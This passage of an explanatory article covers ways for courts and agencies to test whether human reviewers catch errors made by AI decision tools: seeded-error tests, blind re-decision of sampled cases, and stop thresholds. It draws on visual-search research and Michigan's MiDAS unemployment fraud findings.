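| Provisional decision, 10:11 | Release with text reminders, fairly sure | Shows her view before the scores could affect it |
| Final decision and reason | The same, because a hospital letter explains the missed hearing | Lets others check the override |
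| What happened later | No appeal, attended court | Shows which errors came to light, and when |

For an LLM, the record needs to include the versions of both the prompt and the model, since a change to either can change the output. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, would also record who adopted the recommendation and whether that person could have overridden it.

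The last row takes the most work, because a mistake may surface months later in another office. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI companies' own research, proposes reporting how serious each late-discovered defect was and how long it took to find. If errors typically take 14 months to surface, finding none in the first year is very weak evidence that the tool made none.

### Numbers with two explanations

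A court can easily misread the measures it computes from these records, because good review and no review can produce the same number. The readings in this table are invented.

| Measure | Reading | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97% | The tool is accurate | Nobody examines its output |
| Review time | The median falls from six minutes to two | People have learned where to find the evidence | They no longer open the file |
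| Overrides by decision-maker | One judge overrides 30%, her colleagues 12% | She hears the most unusual cases | She distrusts the tool whatever the evidence |
| Overrides by group | Judges override recommendations to release for 15% of black defendants and 8% of white ones | The tool lacks a relevant fact that is more common in one group | Judges treat similar people differently |
| Reversals on appeal | They fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 decisions | Decisions have improved | Fewer people realise that they have grounds to appeal |
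| Spread between decision-makers | It halves | They now notice the same facts | They all follow the same error |

Other parts of the record can often distinguish between the two explanations. If provisional decisions already matched the tool in 95% of cases, the advice accounts for little of the 97% agreement. If review time falls but people still open the linked source page, they have probably become quicker. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues recorded the seconds spent on each decision and the edits to each draft, so an agency can collect this kind of detail.

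A court shouldn't turn any of these numbers into a target. If it requires judges to override the tool in at least 5% of cases, they will do so whether or not the tool was wrong.

### Planting errors to see how many people catch

A seeded error test measures directly how often people catch wrong outputs. Someone who knows the work takes closed files with known answers, replaces the tool's output with a wrong one, and mixes these files into ordinary work.

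The planted errors should resemble real ones, so it is best to base them on mistakes the court has already found through appeals and corrections. The tester changes one detail and leaves the style alone. She might add the brother's conviction to a score sheet, move a limitation date by a year, or delete the tenant's text message from a draft ruling. A misspelled name at the top of the page would be too easy to spot and make the reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are.

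Some of the errors planted to test reviewers should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. These reviewers were AI systems, but people also find omissions harder to spot than other errors in a draft ruling.

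If a court tests reviewers by planting errors in closed files, no party suffers when a reviewer misses one. But a judge may recognise an old file, and the test leaves out the hearing. The court could instead plant errors in live cases, using software that holds back the order after the judge signs it and alerts her to the error before the order reaches anyone. By then she has seen a false score and may not be able to disregard it, so a colleague who hasn't seen it should decide the case. The resulting delay would be unacceptable for someone waiting in jail. Whether the files are closed or live, judges should know that the court runs such tests, but not when.

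The test should include correct outputs too, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors but also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If a tool were wrong in 8% of 10,000 cases, reviewers with those rates would object to 352 wrong outputs and 920 correct ones.

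#### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain that people who expect few targets demand more evidence before reporting one, and may also stop looking sooner. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern.

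This research is about images, so it may not transfer to legal files. It may also overstate the problem for judges, because in several studies that Caruso and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges seldom get that feedback.

A test that plants errors in the tool's outputs may overstate how many errors reviewers usually catch if it makes errors much more common than usual. Suppose a court handles 2,000 outputs in three months and 8% of them are wrong. Planting 60 more errors raises the share to about 11%, and reviewers may not notice the difference. If only 1% are wrong, the same 60 make errors four times as common, so the court should spread them over a year.

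Planting errors may make people more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the ordinary searches. Adding planted Ts, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real ones without noticeably more false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A court that plants only false citations may therefore get better at finding them without becoming more likely to notice a missing witness.

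Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tested seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. For serious decisions, it is better to use planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes than to use them in place of a second reviewer.

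#### What the catch rate means

Suppose reviewers catch 39 of 60 planted errors. The catch rate is 65%, and the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 60) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points

If *e* is the tool's error rate and *c* the catch rate, and people catch live errors as often as planted ones, then

Share of decisions with an uncaught error = *e*(1 − *c*) = 0.08 × 0.35 = 2.8%

That is 280 decisions in 10,000. The margin on the catch rate alone makes it anything from about 185 to 375.

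The mix of errors can matter more than the margin. Suppose the reviewers caught 30 of 35 wrong facts but only 9 of 25 omissions. If three-quarters of the tool's real errors are omissions, reviewers would catch about 48% of them overall and miss about 410 errors in 10,000 decisions.

### Deciding a sample of cases again

A court can only plant errors it has thought of. To find others, it can have a second decision-maker decide a random sample of finished cases again. This person uses the same file and a recording of any hearing, but doesn't see the tool's output or the first decision. When the two decisions differ, a panel considers whether one was wrong or both were defensible. The sample must include cases in which the judge agreed with the tool, because uncaught errors will be there. Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

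Suppose a court decides 300 cases again and the panel finds nine errors. That is 3%, with a plausible range of about 1.4% to 5.6%, which fits the 2.8% that the seeded test predicted. If the panel had found 24 errors, or 8%, the prediction would have been far too low. That could happen if the planted errors were too easy to spot, or if many of the mistakes came from the judges and not the tool.

This method takes much more work per error, because the court has to read 300 files to find nine errors. Some agencies already do part of it. Magesh and colleagues note that quality teams review a random sample of unemployment decisions every quarter, although the original decision may anchor a reviewer who can see it.

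Random review is also useful when the tool's job is to flag errors, because reviewers who look only at flagged cases won't see the errors it missed. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target when the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 25.

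If two people share the same mistaken view of the law, they will agree, and the panel will never see the case. At least one panel member should therefore come from outside the office that makes the decisions.

### The Michigan fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud, among other tasks. It decided many cases with nobody involved. Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup until 7 August 2015, and that the agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early check of some of the cases found 93% of the fraud findings wrong. The complete review appears in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

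| Who handled the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Reversals totaled 43,928, according to SBAM, a Michigan business association. The agency said that most of these people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. They could still face seized wages, foreclosure and bankruptcy, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped.

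A person's involvement in a case is not proof of oversight. An investigator had handled every case in the second row of the table, and nearly half of the findings were wrong. The investigators may have reduced the error rate, but the two rows can't show this because the cases may have differed.

The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives wage averaging as the main reason for the reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of such cases reversed by May 2017, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and claims benefits. Averaging makes it look as if he earned $500 every week, including weeks when he reported no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

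Appeals gave the clearest early sign. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions. If the agency had checked the first 30 appeal results, it would probably have seen only two or three fraud findings upheld. But the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, so many results came late. Appeals also resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, and the agency could have argued that those cases were unusual.

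Blind re-decision would have answered that objection within weeks. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a random sample of 30 would almost certainly contain at least 20 errors. A panel of staff who had learned to average wages might have repeated the mistake, but an appeals judge or a claimants' lawyer might have questioned it. A seeded error test would have been less useful, because the people planting the errors would not have included a method they believed was correct.

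### Changes after the first year

A new model version can have the same error rate as the old one but be wrong about different cases. Suppose both versions get 184 of 200 test files right, but 12 of the new version's 16 errors are in files that the old one handled correctly. The court should run the same closed files through each version before using it, list the new errors, and plant some of them in the next test.

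The cases can also change while the tool stays the same. If a county starts sending text reminders, fewer people miss court, and a PSA score of 4 overstates the risk. The court can check each year what share of released people with each score missed a hearing. A sudden rise in cases unlike those used to develop the tool, such as prosecutions for a new offence, is a reason to check sooner.

Attention is likely to fade when a tool is usually right. The visual search experiments are the nearest recent evidence, and Darapaneni and colleagues cite older research in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid. Repeated seeded tests can track this, but with only 60 errors in each test, a drop in the catch rate from 65% to 50% could still be due to chance. The court should therefore repeat a test of that size before drawing conclusions.

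Loss of skill is harder to notice, because decisions stay good as long as the tool works well. A court can measure it by having everyone decide one in twenty cases, chosen at random, without the tool, then checking those decisions blind. If unaided decision-makers made errors in 10% of 300 cases at the start and 17% of 300 a few years later, chance would be unlikely to explain the increase. The unaided cases also give people practice, which they will need if the court has to switch the tool off.

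### Testing whether oversight meets the law

A regulator may also want to know whether a court meets its legal duty to provide effective oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect methods for checking this to range from checklists to experiments. The table places the methods described above between these two.

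| Method | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Staff received training and the system has a stop button | That anyone catches errors |
| Review of logs | People opened the files and had time to read them | That they thought about what they read |
| Seeded error test | Reviewers caught a known share of certain errors | That they catch other kinds as often |
| Blind re-decision | How many decisions contain an error that the panel can recognise | What caused the error, or whether the panel shares it |
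| Experiment comparing two review designs | Which one works better for these people and files | That it will work elsewhere or next year |

Checklists are cheap and easy to compare between courts, but a court could satisfy every item without catching a single error. Langer and colleagues add that designers could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. They suggest running experiments when a checklist gives no clear answer, but worry that experiments need expertise, may produce results that don't transfer between settings, and might need repeating after every software update or change of staff.

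The workload is a stronger objection for a small company than for a court with thousands of similar files. If each planted error takes an hour to prepare and twelve minutes to review, a test with 60 errors takes 72 hours, plus time for the correct outputs. A regulator could reasonably require one such test a year and another after a major update. It would still have to decide what share of the errors reviewers must catch, which depends on how much harm an uncaught error does.

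### Who may see figures on individual judges

Airports already monitor individual screeners in this way. Becker and colleagues describe software that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

Copying this for judges would be a mistake, partly for statistical reasons. If 12 judges split 60 planted errors evenly, each gets five. Even if every judge catches 65% in the long run, about three of them will catch two or fewer by chance, so a ranking of the judges would mostly reflect luck.

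Pressure over how often a judge overrides the tool could push her into following it, which would undermine her independence. She should see her own override rate beside the anonymous range for her colleagues, so she can consider why she differs. A committee of judges could see figures labelled with code numbers instead of names, and use them to decide on training or repairs to the tool. Court managers and the public need only the totals, and the vendor needs the tool's errors without judges' names. Nobody should use override rates to decide pay, promotion or the assignment of cases.

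How a judge decides cases is protected, but the committee can ask whether she read the files, because that is part of doing her job. If the log suggests that she repeatedly signs drafts without reading the files, for example by signing forty in ten minutes, the committee should identify her and ask for an explanation, since she may have read them on paper. If she has none, the committee should refer the matter to the body that already handles complaints about judges, and give it the times from the log but not her override rate.

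A defendant might object that this secrecy could hide a judge who overrides release recommendations mainly when the defendant is black. Publishing override rates by group for the whole court would reveal a general pattern. To check one judge, the committee could have a panel decide a sample of that judge's cases blind, though it would need many files to tell bias from chance. Agency officials have weaker claims to secrecy because they work under supervision, but their managers have the same difficulty telling bias from chance in a small number of cases.

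### Deciding in advance when to stop

A court that has spent money and political capital on a tool will find reasons to dismiss bad results. It should therefore write down which results would make it act, and name someone who can switch the tool off without asking the vendor. The thresholds here are examples.

| Result | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Fewer than 30 of 60 | Shorten case lists and retest within a month; if the result is the same, stop showing recommendations |
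| Errors found by blind re-decision | 15 or more in 300 cases | Pause the tool for that kind of case and find the cause |
| Appeals | Judges uphold fewer than half of the first 30 | Pause and have outsiders decide 30 random unappealed cases within two weeks |
| New model version | It makes a serious error on a test file that the old version got right | Keep the old version until the vendor fixes the fault |
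| Errors by group | The rate in one group is at least double another's in two successive samples | Stop using the tool for the affected cases while a panel examines them |
| Missing records | More than 2% of decisions in a month | Have someone review those cases again and fix the logging before new cases go through |
| Serious harm, such as jailing someone on another person's record | One case | Correct it the same day and search for others with the same fault |

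Thresholds should allow for chance. If reviewers catch 65% of errors on average, the chance that they will catch fewer than 30 in a test with 60 errors is less than 1%. If their average has dropped to 45%, the chance is roughly three in four. A court that watches many numbers will still get false alarms, so the usual response to a single bad test is to test again.

Switching the tool off prevents new errors but does not correct past ones. In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, but it did not finish reviewing the past findings until two years later. The plan for stopping the tool should specify who will reopen earlier cases, how they will find them in the logs, and whether collection of money or other penalties will pause during the review. It should also provide enough trained staff to decide cases without the tool from the next morning.
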